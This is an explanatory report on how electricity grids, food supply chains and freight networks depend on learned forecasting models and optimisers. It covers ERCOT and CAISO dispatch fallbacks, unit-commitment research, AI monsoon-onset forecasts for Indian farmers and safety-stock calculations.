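# Dependence of energy, food and logistics systems on AI forecasting and optimisation

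## What does it mean for an infrastructure to depend on an optimiser?

Operators of electricity grids, food supply chains and freight networks must commit to plans before they know what customers will want. A grid operator schedules power stations for tomorrow evening, and a supermarket chain orders Thursday's milk on Tuesday. Two kinds of software now do much of this planning. A forecasting model estimates a future quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. An optimiser uses the forecasts, along with costs and limits, to find the best available choice of which power stations to run, how much to order or which route to drive. Some of this software consists of learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting them to past data rather than from rules or equations written by people.

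An infrastructure depends on its optimiser to the extent that service would get worse if the optimiser disappeared today. The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence, because a simpler method may be ready to replace the optimiser.

### One decision, from data to frequency

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances supply and demand for more than 27 million customers with about 1,250 generating units (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). It runs a market each day for the next day's electricity. Under ERCOT's manual for the day-ahead desk (2026), an engineer begins at 5:00 by checking that a fresh copy of grid data has arrived from the control-room software. The engineer also confirms that the companies trading in the market can see the transmission outages, the weather assumptions, the wind forecast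 and the seven-day demand forecast. After checking the companies' submissions and the clearing program's settings, the engineer closes the submission window and starts the clearing run, in which the optimiser selects the offers to accept. The desk normally finishes by 13:30.

On the day itself, a second optimiser takes over from the first. Every few minutes, this "security-constrained economic dispatch" program computes how much each plant should produce, at the lowest cost that keeps the power lines within their limits. Plants adjust their output, which affects the grid's frequency. Frequency stays near 60 hertz while generation matches consumption and drops when generation falls short. The next run uses new measurements, so it takes the effects of the last one into account. ERCOT (2025) makes its real-time operator responsible for monitoring the dispatch program, holding frequency within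 tolerance and responding to errors in the weather and demand forecasts.

People intervene in this loop at many points. Under the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) procedure *Day-Ahead Market* (2026), CAISO dispatchers review grid studies from four days before the operating day and enter reserve requirements by 8:30 on the morning before it. They also telephone the owners of very slow-starting plants, as a manual backup to the software that commits those plants two days ahead.

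### Learned models, classical optimisation and fixed rules

Engineers call the choice of which plants to start "unit commitment". In a simple form, the task is to minimise, summed over all hours:

*running cost + start-up cost + (penalty × energy not supplied) + (penalty × surplus energy)*

Generation plus any shortage, minus any surplus, must equal the demand left after wind and solar. Each plant must also stay within its minimum and maximum output, change output no faster than its limit allows, and stay on or off for a minimum time after switching. With 51 plants, there are more than two quadrillion on-off combinations for a single hour. In this formulation, forecast demand is a single fixed number, so the optimiser makes no allowance for forecast error unless a planner adds one.

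The industry standard is mixed-integer linear programming, a form of classical mathematical optimisation that represents every limit exactly and bounds how far the answer is from the best possible one. A fixed rule adds plants, cheapest first, until capacity covers demand with some margin, without searching for the best schedule. A learned model produces a schedule from patterns learned in training.

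*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) tested all three on a 51-plant version of the Irish test system, with 72-hour schedules. Agents that learned from scratch, by trial and error, switched on about twice as many plants as the optimal schedule and cost 39–64% more. The cheapest-first rule came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, or 10–24% when unserved demand was priced in. The agents that learned from scratch kept spare plants on because their decisions varied at random during training, and without spares a random switch-off could cause a very expensive shortage. Agents that first imitated the solver's schedules and then cautiously trained further came within 2.6% of the optimum, and beat the cheapest-first rule when shortages were priced in.

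Combining the learned agent with a classical solver gave a more practical result. When Pramita and O'Sullivan let the agent settle the on-off decisions it was confident about and left the rest to the solver, the solver ran 3.8 to 8.5 times faster and came within 0.10–0.25% of the best solution. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a neural network to predict a schedule, which later stages repair and pass to a solver. The network's raw predictions satisfied all the limits in only 31.6% of cases, according to Pramita and O'Sullivan, but the full pipeline did so every time. Both tests used simplified systems without transmission lines, and Pramita and O'Sullivan also assumed perfect forecasts, so the percentages don't predict performance on a working grid. The tests are still relevant to dependence, because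 if the learned part of such a hybrid became unavailable, the solver would still produce a schedule, but it would take longer.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for this layering. A schedule that breaks a capacity limit is useless because nobody can carry it out. Generative models produce likely continuations of past patterns and cannot guarantee that a schedule will respect such limits, so the paper has classical optimisation enforce them. The argument is conceptual and not backed by a field trial, though the 31.6% figure fits it well. A layer of hard limits will reject an impossible schedule, but it will not catch a feasible schedule built for the wrong demand.

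Working systems also combine machine learning with conventional methods. In 2025 ERCOT used machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and a rule-based program to search for pricing errors. It listed using machine learning to speed up its network optimisation only as a possibility.

### Degrees of authority

The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on how much authority it has to act. At the lowest level, it advises. ERCOT's battery forecasts, for example, appear in a web tool that staff consult when they analyse the market. At the next level, a person approves its choice. Under the procedure in CAISO's *Market Disruption* (2026), a generation dispatcher reviews the real-time market's instructions and allows them to go out to plants. At the highest level, the system acts alone, as automatic frequency control does when it sends plants small corrections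 between dispatch runs.

The boundary between approving a system's decisions and letting it act alone is less clear in practice than on an organisation chart. A dispatcher with a few minutes to review instructions for hundreds of plants can spot a gross error but can hardly redo the calculation. Dai and colleagues accordingly describe autonomy along several dimensions, including the range of actions open to the system, its authority to commit the organisation, its speed, and how a person can override it. Two systems with the same formal sign-off can differ a great deal in their speed and in how a person can override them.

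### The removal test

Dependence can be estimated by asking what would be lost a minute, a day and a week after the optimiser was removed. The loss is the difference between how the system performs with the optimiser and how it performs with the fallback, the simpler human or automatic method that takes over.

A minute after the dispatch program stopped, a Texan would have lost almost nothing. According to ERCOT's real-time manual (2026), the control system waits 425 seconds for a new dispatch solution before it activates "emergency base points", a stand-in set of output instructions. The operator then watches the remaining reserve and adjusts these instructions by hand. Losing automatic frequency control is more urgent. The operator has to find a company with enough room to move its plants' output up or down, and tell it by voice to hold the frequency of the whole grid. The company repeats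 the instruction back. The test therefore gives different results for different programs in the same control room.

When real-time dispatch fails in California, power plants receive the advisory instructions from the last successful run, which last about an hour. Once those run out, CAISO, the grid operator, tells plants either to stay at their last instruction or to follow the day-ahead schedule, and its dispatchers give individual orders where needed. CAISO expects every plant owner to be able to take manual control.

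A day without the optimiser is harder to manage than a shorter outage, because the fallback for a shorter outage is the day-ahead schedule, which expires. Europe's electricity exchanges compute day-ahead prices jointly, and their NEMO Committee's fallback manual provides for an exchange to publish separate local results if it drops out of the joint calculation. An earlier version of the Irish market had a cruder fallback, described in a presentation by its regulator, the SEM Committee. If the scheduling software found no valid solution even with extra running time, the market operator used a suitable previous day as the basis for settling accounts. Such methods keep a market running, but less efficiently.

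There is much less evidence about how these systems would cope with a week without the optimiser. In January 2005 the US energy regulator, FERC, required the Midwest's grid operator to detail how it would return to decentralised operation if its new central market failed. The market had not yet opened, so the old arrangement was still recent and the staff to run it were presumably still there. Pramita and O'Sullivan's cheapest-first rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of losing the optimiser, with running costs rising by a few per cent and some demand going unserved. The effect would probably be larger on a real grid, with congested lines and imperfect forecasts. Food shops would feel the loss more slowly, because the stock on their shelves would last through the first minute and usually the first day. A week would be harder, especially where stocks are thin.

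How much an infrastructure uses an optimiser is a poor guide to how much it depends on one. A commuter may open a navigation app every morning for a route she knows by heart, and without it she would lose ten minutes on a bad day. Grid operators run their optimisers constantly, and individual runs often fail, but the grid does not go dark each time. CAISO counted 55 market disruptions in December 2021, with 15 failed real-time dispatch runs on the 16th from an application problem. TCAP's *ERCOT operator error causes chaotic system crash*, an account from a Texas consumer coalition, describes a larger failure, in which a technician loaded test data into ERCOT's live energy management system and brought it down. Bill Barnes, energy director of the generation company NRG, called the result "pure chaos" from a market perspective, but by this account the failure created no blackout risk. Conversely,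 a program that runs once a week may be indispensable if nobody remembers how to do the task without it.

### Wrong and absent

An optimiser can fail by producing no answer or by continuing to produce wrong answers on time and in the usual format. These failures call for different defences, as ERCOT's manual shows. If the dispatch program produces nothing new for 425 seconds, the fallback starts automatically. If the program receives faulty input and "gives erroneous results", an operator has to notice the problem and start the same fallback by hand. The manual also covers an intermediate case. When a supporting program that calculates plants' limits fails, the dispatch program still shows as available although its results are invalid, and the operator's cue is a red status message on another display.

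A timer is enough to detect that an optimiser has stopped producing answers. Detecting a wrong answer requires an independent estimate of the right one, and the optimiser is usually there because nobody can work that out by hand. On 31 March 2025, according to notices relayed by the consultancy Energy GPS (2025), ERCOT announced that an issue during routine maintenance had caused its dispatch program to consider certain overloads incorrectly on the 28th and 29th. Dispatch had continued on both days. ERCOT also traced most anomalies in its market prices to erroneous input data for the dispatch program, and acknowledged that some issues could remain undetected for over six months. These price errors hurt whoever overpaid and need not have endangered supply, so the comparison with 425 seconds is not like-for-like, but it gives a fair sense of how differently the two failures behave.

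All of these cases involved ordinary software and its data, with no learned model at fault. Learned models can also fail without a bug or faulty input, because conditions have changed from those they were trained on. This change is called distribution shift. Similarly, a café owner who has learned from two years of weekdays how many croissants to bake will bake too many after the office across the road closes. When distribution shift affects a model, the software runs as it did before and status displays show no fault.

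Whether an error harms anyone depends first on the buffer, which is the spare capacity, stock or time that absorbs the error before someone goes without. A second carton of milk in the fridge is a buffer against a forgotten shopping trip, but it also hides the lapse until both cartons are empty. Grid reserves can hide a poor forecast in the same way.

When the buffer runs out, the problem may spread. In a cascading failure, one part fails and overloads or starves others, which fail in turn. For example, a crash closes a motorway, drivers divert through a nearby town and jam its main street, and the cars that follow block the side roads. In a common-mode failure, a shared cause disables several parts directly. Two alarm clocks on the same socket both stop in a power cut, so adding a third clock to that socket would give no extra protection.

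## Which electricity decisions already rely on learned models?

Most learned models used in electricity systems make forecasts. They estimate tomorrow's demand, the output of wind and solar farms, or the charge left in batteries, and a classical optimiser or a person then uses these estimates to decide what to do. The main exceptions are on the customer's side of the meter, where software turns down heating or delays a washing machine without anyone approving each step.

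The public record of these uses is patchy. In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked the state's utility regulator for a full inventory of utilities' AI use. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), his office knows that utilities use AI but cannot find out from public sources how much. New York's regulator has ordered its utilities to report on their AI use twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses there, none of which involves controlling how much power flows where.

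*The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, draws on a working group's survey of 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. The group then chose five uses based on their maturity and the industry's interest in them: renewable energy forecasting, congestion management, visual inspection of equipment, sorting of control-room alarms, and "dynamic security assessment", which predicts whether the grid would stay stable after a sudden fault. The survey covered tools under consideration as well as tools in use, so inclusion on the list does not prove that a tool is in service.

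### Forecasts for the next hours and days

CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that forecasts a few minutes or hours ahead help operators balance supply and demand in real time, while forecasts a day or more ahead let them schedule reserves before demand spikes. ERCOT argues that older forecasting methods rely on linear models and miss the nonlinear relationships in a modern grid. For example, a rise from 20°C to 25°C barely changes how much electricity a city uses, whereas a rise from 35°C to 40°C makes every air conditioner work harder. A straight line fitted to both ranges will be wrong in both, but a learned model can fit the curve if its training data include enough hot days.

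Some operators already use learned forecasts. In pv magazine's *KI im Stromnetz* (2026), Thomas Dederichs, a manager at a grid operator, says his company uses AI to improve its forecasts of balancing energy, which operators call on at short notice to correct mismatches between supply and demand. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that American utilities also use AI to help forecast demand. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is shifting towards AI-driven forecasting through a partnership with Google, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

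India appears to be at an earlier stage. Hindustan Times' *'Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance'* reports that the power minister, Manohar Lal Khattar, said AI could bring accurate forecasts of demand and renewable output to the country's 555-gigawatt system, and that the government was still exploring the idea. The evidence on China is thinner. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) found AI applications already in the electricity systems of China, the United States, the European Union and the UK, but this does not establish which decisions in China rely on them.

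ERCOT gives the most detail about learned forecasts in service, those for battery charge and large flexible loads. Both update every hour and predict conditions two hours, a day and a week ahead. Battery charge matters because a battery that is empty by 8 p.m. cannot help meet the evening peak. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of learned model, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of errors peculiar to one model, but it helps less when conditions differ from the history that all seven models presumably learned from. The neural network probably has few examples of the extreme weather it is meant to forecast.

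ERCOT's staff use these forecasts only as advice, so a bad one does no damage unless someone relies on it. Forecasts of total demand, wind and sunshine affect decisions more directly, because the software and traders that set the day-ahead schedule use them.

A good forecasting model can also go unused. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, tested a learned model of net interchange, the power it exchanges with neighbouring grids. *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model did exceptionally well on some of the connections and that PJM planned to put it into service. But volunteers with other jobs had built it, nobody was available to maintain it, and PJM ended the project.

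### Starting plants and setting their output

Learned models for choosing which plants to start are still at the research stage. The hybrids described earlier, in which a neural network gives a classical solver a head start, ran on simplified test systems. ECMWF (2025), the European weather-forecasting centre, describes a European demonstrator with a similar aim, in which a neural network would predict optimal solutions for the power system almost instantly, without running a solver. Its developers plan to train and check the network on simulations.

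Dispatch is still mostly classical optimisation. In outline, the program minimises

*the sum over all plants of (cost per unit × output)*

while total output equals forecast demand, every plant stays within its limits, and no power line carries more than it safely can. The last condition covers accidents too. Under the N-1 rule, the loss of any one component must not overload the rest.

An invented example shows why the explicit limits matter. A city needs 900 megawatts (MW). A plant outside the city can produce 1,000 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant inside it can produce 500 MW at $60. Two identical lines connect the outside plant to the city, and each can carry 600 MW. Together they may carry only 600 MW, because if one failed, the other would have to carry the full load. The cheapest permitted combination is 600 MW from the outside plant and 300 MW from the gas plant, for $30,000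 an hour.

A learned model trained to imitate such answers might return 650 MW and 250 MW. The error is small and saves $2,000 an hour, but it exposes the city to an overload if one line fails. A classical optimiser cannot return that answer, because the line limit is part of the problem it solves. Its solution also gives the cost of one more megawatt-hour, $60 in the city and $20 outside it, which a market can use as prices to pay plants. Companies that lost money because of an approximate answer could reasonably dispute the prices it produced.

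The limits do not protect against a bad forecast. Suppose the forecast for the following evening is 580 MW. The outside plant can cover that alone, so the day-ahead schedule leaves the gas plant off. If demand turns out to be 680 MW and the gas plant takes eight hours to start, dispatch can deliver no more than 600 MW, and the city is 80 MW short even though the optimiser worked correctly. Planners hold reserves against such errors, and the amount depends on how wrong they expect the forecast to be. A learned forecast can therefore determine which plants are running, and whether there are enough of them, even if the model does not control dispatch.

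ERCOT is interested in using machine learning to speed up its network optimisation because limited computing time restricts how many situations it can study in real time. It is already developing a learned tool that compares the data going into dispatch with real-time prices and looks for combinations that seem wrong. The tool is meant to improve on the current rule-based search, and ERCOT reports faster diagnosis in early results. The people who check market results would act on the tool's warnings, so it would affect dispatch only indirectly.

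### Control in seconds, and help for the control room

ERCOT lists automatic frequency control, which works in seconds, as a possible use of reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error), but not as one of its own current uses. Learned controllers for the whole grid are still at the research stage.

Work on advice for control-room staff is further along. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The research institute RAND makes the stronger claim that grid operators in the US and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, creating a grid that works faster than people can respond. However, RAND names no operator, and the accounts from ERCOT and PJM describe much more cautious use.

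PJM's work on emergency power cuts is a good example of that caution. In 2022 a derecho, a fast-moving line of violent thunderstorms, struck the area served by the utility American Electric Power. With 16 transmission outages already, PJM ordered the utility to disconnect some customers in advance, because a further failure might have cascaded. PJM's tools and procedures suit one possible failure and one overloaded line at a time, but here it had to guard against ten possible failures, with several limits at risk.

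PJM's researchers later proposed a method for such cases. An optimiser calculates how much demand to cut to ease all the overloads together, and a learned clustering model suggests alternative groups of local lines to switch off. The tests succeeded, but participants in an internal PJM discussion concluded that if PJM adopted the method, an operator would have to verify each plan before it went to a utility.

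Several other PJM trials did not lead to a tool in regular use. One model used outage tickets to predict when new equipment would go live, but it needed too much data preparation, and PJM kept people doing the job. Another mapped how a storm's effects on electricity demand spread, but didn't show how to respond to them. Walter and colleagues chose these cases for their lessons, so they probably overstate how often learned tools fail at PJM. The cases do suggest that tools are often kept out of the control room for reasons other than accuracy.

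### Buildings, batteries and data centres

Customers and battery owners can give software more freedom than a grid operator can, because a mistake in one building hardly affects the grid. RAND looked at two such applications that have come into use in recent years, and in both the software acts on its own output. "Load reduction" adjusts a commercial building's heating and cooling to hold the temperature with less energy. "Load shifting" moves consumption to cheaper hours.

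Data centres are starting to test the same idea. In December 2025, the start-up Emerald AI led a UK pilot in which software cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute during simulated grid strain, while keeping its most critical computing running. National Grid Partners, which invests in Emerald AI, reported these figures in its *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026). A simulated emergency is also an easier test than a real one.

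Battery owners earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive, a task well suited to a forecasting model and an optimiser. ERCOT lists battery optimisation and market bidding as possible uses of reinforcement learning, but its review does not make clear how many owners already trade this way. ERCOT also suggests using machine learning to predict when batteries will charge and discharge. Where learned models run the batteries, the predicting model would have to forecast the behaviour of other models, each of which may change whenever its owner retrains it.

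### What RAND's cold week measured

The best available estimate of what these tools could do for energy security comes from a RAND study by van Soest and colleagues. They used PyPSA, an open power-system model, to simulate one very cold week in Europe, comparing a system with widespread AI applications to one with none.

Load reduction more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Load shifting had little effect on prices, but it improved reserves and smoothed sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing. This pattern makes sense for a week when heating caused the shortage, because using less energy helps in every hour, while shifting use helps only if other hours have spare capacity. The researchers caution that their approach may have obscured the benefits of grid-side applications such as the turbine control.

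The results are evidence about reducing demand more than about AI, because the simulation assumed the effects of each application and did not run a learned controller. It compared each application with having none, so it did not measure how much of the gain an ordinary programmable thermostat would have produced. One extreme week is also a poor basis for estimating annual savings.

The study found that combining AI applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. In a separate working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid with a growing number of AI-equipped operators. Performance held steady at first but declined once enough operators had AI, because those without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected actions. Both findings are predictions from models rather than observations of a working grid.

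### Why adoption is slow

Operators have reason to want these tools because wind and solar output varies with the weather, new data centres add demand quickly, and staff spend hours on checks that software might do faster. In National Grid Partners' survey of US utility innovation leaders, 78% reported deploying at least one AI application to manage interconnection demand, meaning requests from customers and plants to join the grid. This figure does not measure how many utilities run the grid with AI. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) describes ERCOT's work with MIT, which also concerns planning new connections.

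The same survey found that 84% of organisations took more than a year to get from a pilot to full use, up from 66% in 2024. ERCOT lists obstacles that help explain the delay. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. It has hired for knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build learned models, and security standards restrict its use of cloud computing. Models also need continual retuning as the grid changes. Accountability is also a problem. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not "reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

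### Ranking the uses by what would be lost

The removal test must distinguish losing a forecast from losing the learned model that produces it. A grid with no demand forecast would be in serious trouble within a day, but one that lost only its learned forecast could return to an older statistical one and lose only the difference in accuracy. The ranking below applies the test to the learned model alone. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody appears to have run the experiment.

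| Use, from greatest loss to least | Status of the learned part | Who acts on the output | Likely loss if it disappeared today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, wind and solar forecasts | In operation at some operators | Scheduling software, traders, control-room staff | Almost nothing in a minute; larger reserves and higher costs after a day; a greater chance of a serious miss over a week |
| Control of heating and appliances | In operation, extent unknown | The software itself | Higher demand within hours, in the buildings that use it |
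| Battery and flexible-demand forecasts | In operation at ERCOT | Staff analysing the market | Less warning of an evening shortage |
| Inspection, alarm sorting and stability checks | Varies by operator, from research to use | Engineers and operators | Slower work, and some missed faults over a week |
| Emergency cuts by data centres | On trial | The software itself | Very little yet |
| Starting plants, dispatch and frequency control | Research | Researchers | Nothing, because classical methods do the work |

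The second row could move to the top without any change in the technology. The power stations are still open, but if planners saw reserves double in cold weeks and closed some stations in response, the grid would need the building software to get through the next cold week.

The forecasts rank first because they influence so many later decisions. Losing them would have mild effects only while the older method still works and someone knows when to switch to it. PJM has found it hard to know when to switch. Distribution shift can gradually reduce a learned model's accuracy, and Walter and colleagues describe how difficult it is to tell when accuracy has fallen enough to justify returning to the backup system. They add that alarms and dashboards help only if staff are free to respond.

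## How do food and logistics come to rely on demand forecasts and automatic planning?

Shops cover forecast errors with stock, much as grid operators cover them with reserve power stations, and each company decides how much stock to hold. Food companies also need forecasts much further ahead, because growers plant lettuces weeks before any shop knows how many it will sell. Software can make or recommend at least six kinds of decision about those lettuces on their way from field to shelf, although people on many farms and in small shops still make these decisions unaided.

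| Step | Decision | Forecast behind it | What covers a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting and field work | When and how much to sow, water and spray | Weather, and sales at harvest time | Irrigation, seed for a second sowing |
| Harvest and packing | Which fields to cut, how many crews to call in | Ripeness, weather, the next few days' orders | Overtime, crops that can wait in the field |
| Warehouse allocation | How many cases each shop gets | Each shop's sales | Stock in the warehouse |
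| Vehicle routing | Which lorry visits which shops, in what order | Driving and unloading times | Spare lorries, slack in the timetable |
| Staff rosters | Who works when | Customers and deliveries per hour | Overtime, staff on call |
| Store orders | How much to request | Sales until the delivery arrives | Stock in the shop |

Most of these decisions rely on the same sales forecast. If it is 10% too low, the grower, the packing house and the warehouse may each plan for 10% too little. Their plans will still match, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

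Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues in a 2026 opinion article that AI tools now forecast demand, optimise planting, prioritise shipments and manage stock across most stages of the UK food system. He gives no adoption figures. The evidence is more detailed on when Indian farmers sow, a decision at the start of the chain.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

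About 45% of India's net sown area depends on rain, according to Mint's *Monsoon rainfall in 2026 fourth-lowest since 2001, says IMD* (2026). Seeds sown in the first showers may die if a long dry spell follows, while a farmer who waits too long loses part of the growing season.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when lasting rain would begin in their area, according to *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026). Farmers previously had little to plan with. The India Meteorological Department predicts weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date correlates only weakly with the start of the rains elsewhere. Its short-term forecasts of the monsoon's progress cover only the next one to three days.

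According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the project's researchers tested seven weather models on nearly 60 monsoon seasons and chose two. AIFS, from ECMWF, is a purely learned model, while Google's NeuralGCM combines atmospheric physics with neural networks. The project defined the monsoon's onset as the first wet spell not soon followed by a long dry spell, so predicting it 15 days ahead takes a 45-day rainfall forecast. Neither model was enough on its own, because current AI models lack skill at that range.

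Aitken and colleagues filled the gap with a statistical model of what a farmer would already expect. It starts from the dates on which the rains began in past years and rules out the dates that have already passed:

*chance of onset next week = share of past years with onset in that week ÷ share of past years with onset still to come*

In one region at about 18° north, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. For a farmer who sees on 26 June that they haven't started, the chance is 42%, which implies that the rains start after that date in about a fifth of years. The final forecast blends this updated estimate with the output of the two AI models, using weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast is for.

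Beyond about a week, the blend reliably improved on what farmers could already expect, but the AI models alone did not. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blend's error was about 15% lower than that of the farmer's expectation one week ahead, and it remained lower, by a smaller margin, up to four weeks ahead. Error here is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with onset counted as 1 and no onset as 0.

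The 2025 season was a hard test because the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models predicted this pattern in forecasts started on 20 May, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). Aitken and colleagues scored the blended forecasts that the project had archived when it issued them, so the forecasts could not have been adjusted in hindsight. The blend's error was about 20% lower than that of a fixed historical average. However, this is only one season, and the historical average is an easier benchmark than the farmer's own expectation, which the blend also beat.

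India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of the farmers surveyed changed their sowing or land preparation because of the forecasts. Aitken and colleagues consider such changes better evidence of a forecast's value than one season's harvest. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may get a lower yield and still be better off for the protection against drought. Their argument holds only if the probabilities are accurate and farmers understand them, since a bad forecast that misled farmers would change their plans too.

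One recipient, Parasnath Tiwari of Madhya Pradesh, switched to more lucrative crops because the message made him confident that the season would be long enough. He presumably earned more, but he risked a greater loss if the rains came late. Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the project, told the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government invests. His figure is a projection made before the project's follow-up surveys, and he has a stake in the result.

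India changed the system for 2026. The government planned to use in-house technology, including physics-based models from the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*. The new system issues a forecast every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (sub-districts), according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). The government puts the forecast's error at four days. The accuracy measured in 2025 was for the earlier blend and may not apply to the new system. Telangana's farmers can receive the forecasts over WhatsApp as text, voice notes or images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*.

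The 2026 season was poor. Mint reports that rainfall was 87% of the long-period average, with June 35.4% below normal, and that by mid-September farmers had sown about 1.5 million hectares less than a year earlier. These totals cannot show whether the local onset forecasts were right, because the rains can begin on the predicted day and still be weak.

IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, but it arrived nine days later, on 4 June. In *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) infer that there is even more room for error in a single farmer's sowing decision. They may be right, but the Kerala date comes from a separate forecast, so the miss is not evidence against the block-level system.

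If the messages stopped today, most farmers could return to the experience and local knowledge they relied on before 2025. The loss would be greater for farmers who had since switched to crops with a long growing season.

India's other field tools also give advice, and people make the decisions. The Press Information Bureau lists a chatbot that had answered more than 9.3 million queries from farmers by December 2025, and a pest-surveillance system that sends advisories to more than 10,000 extension workers, who advise farmers locally. Satellite-guided tractors, by contrast, steer themselves as long as they receive a signal.

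### From the packing house to the shop

A packing house often has to call in its crews before the shops confirm their orders, so it relies on a forecast. If the forecast is too high, the crews cut lettuces that nobody buys, and if it is too low, the packing house pays for overtime or sends out less than the shops wanted. Record-keeping problems can also hold up food, even when the forecast is accurate. Alzuhair points out that companies cannot release, insure or sell a shipment that their digital systems fail to confirm.

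The warehouse then divides up what arrives. Suppose it receives 900 cases and its shops request 1,000 in total. A fixed rule would give every shop 90% of its request. An optimiser with a sales forecast for each shop can send more to those likely to sell out and less to those likely to throw cases away. This wastes less food if the forecasts are right, but if they are wrong, it may leave some shops much shorter of stock than the fixed rule would.

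Planning routes by hand is hard because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of deliveries. A lorry with 15 deliveries can make them in about 1.3 trillion orders. An optimiser looks for a short route that respects delivery times and limits on drivers' hours, and a learned model can supply estimates of how long each journey and unloading will take. If those estimates are too low, the lorry will be late for its last few shops even though the planned route met every delivery time.

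Specialist suppliers provide much of the planning software that large companies use. One of them, Blue Yonder, has more than 3,000 customers, including Tesco, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Asda, Nestlé and the carrier DHL, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms* (2024). Its products use machine learning to help retailers model demand and adjust their stock. Customers also use the company for other tasks, so a ransomware attack on it in 2024 disrupted warehouse systems for fresh food at Morrisons, and staff schedules and pay at Starbucks.

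A customer list is weak evidence of dependence. Tesco and DHL both told ITPro that the attack had not affected them. The warehouse and payroll systems that failed may not have contained a learned model, and the list does not show how many orders, routes or rosters the software sets without a person's approval.

The last decision in the chain is the shop's own order. In a simple system, the software calculates:

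*order = forecast sales until delivery + safety stock − stock in the shop − stock on its way*

Suppose a shop is forecast to sell about 100 lettuces a day and waits four days for a delivery. It needs 400 lettuces to cover the wait, plus 66 as safety stock. Its records show 180 in stock, and another 150 are already on order, so it orders 400 + 66 − 180 − 150, or 136. If theft and spoilage have left only 150 in stock, the order will be 30 too small, even though the forecast was correct.

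A manager could easily check this calculation for one product. A chain with 500 shops, each stocking 20,000 products, has ten million such calculations, so its staff can review only the orders that look unusual. An order that is wrong but looks normal will probably go through.

### How a better forecast shrinks the stock

Safety stock is the buffer against selling more than the forecast. A standard formula sets its size:

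*safety stock = z × σ × √L*

Here σ (sigma) is the typical size of the daily forecast error, measured as a standard deviation, and L is the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving it. The factor z depends on how much risk of running out the company accepts. For a 5% risk before each delivery, z is 1.645. The formula uses the square root of L because errors on different days partly cancel out, so the typical error over four days is only twice that of one day.

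With a daily error of 20 lettuces and a four-day lead time, the shop needs 1.645 × 20 × 2, or about 66 lettuces. If it then adopts a learned model that halves the error to 10, it can hold 33 lettuces, about a third of a day's sales, at the same 5% risk.

The error may later return to 20, either because conditions have changed or because the company has switched from the model back to its old method. The typical error over four days is then 40 lettuces. A buffer of 33 covers only 0.82 times that error, so the shop has about a 21% risk of running out on each order. If it reorders 100 times a year, it would run out about 21 times, compared with 5 times before it adopted the model.

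In the removal test, the old forecasting method is as accurate as it used to be, but the shop is worse off with it than before because it no longer holds the stock that made the method good enough. A company that tests its fallback only for accuracy will miss this. It also has to check whether the old forecasts would be good enough with today's stock levels.

If the ordering software recalculates σ from recent forecast errors, it lowers the safety stock as accuracy improves, without anyone deciding to reduce it. It raises the stock again only after a run of large errors, and only if the supplier has lettuces to spare.

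### What the example assumes

The formula treats each day's error as independent of the previous day's. A hot week can break this assumption by raising salad sales every day. In the extreme case, the errors on all four days are identical and add up to four times the daily error instead of twice. The shop with 33 lettuces and a daily error of 20 would then face a risk of about 34%.

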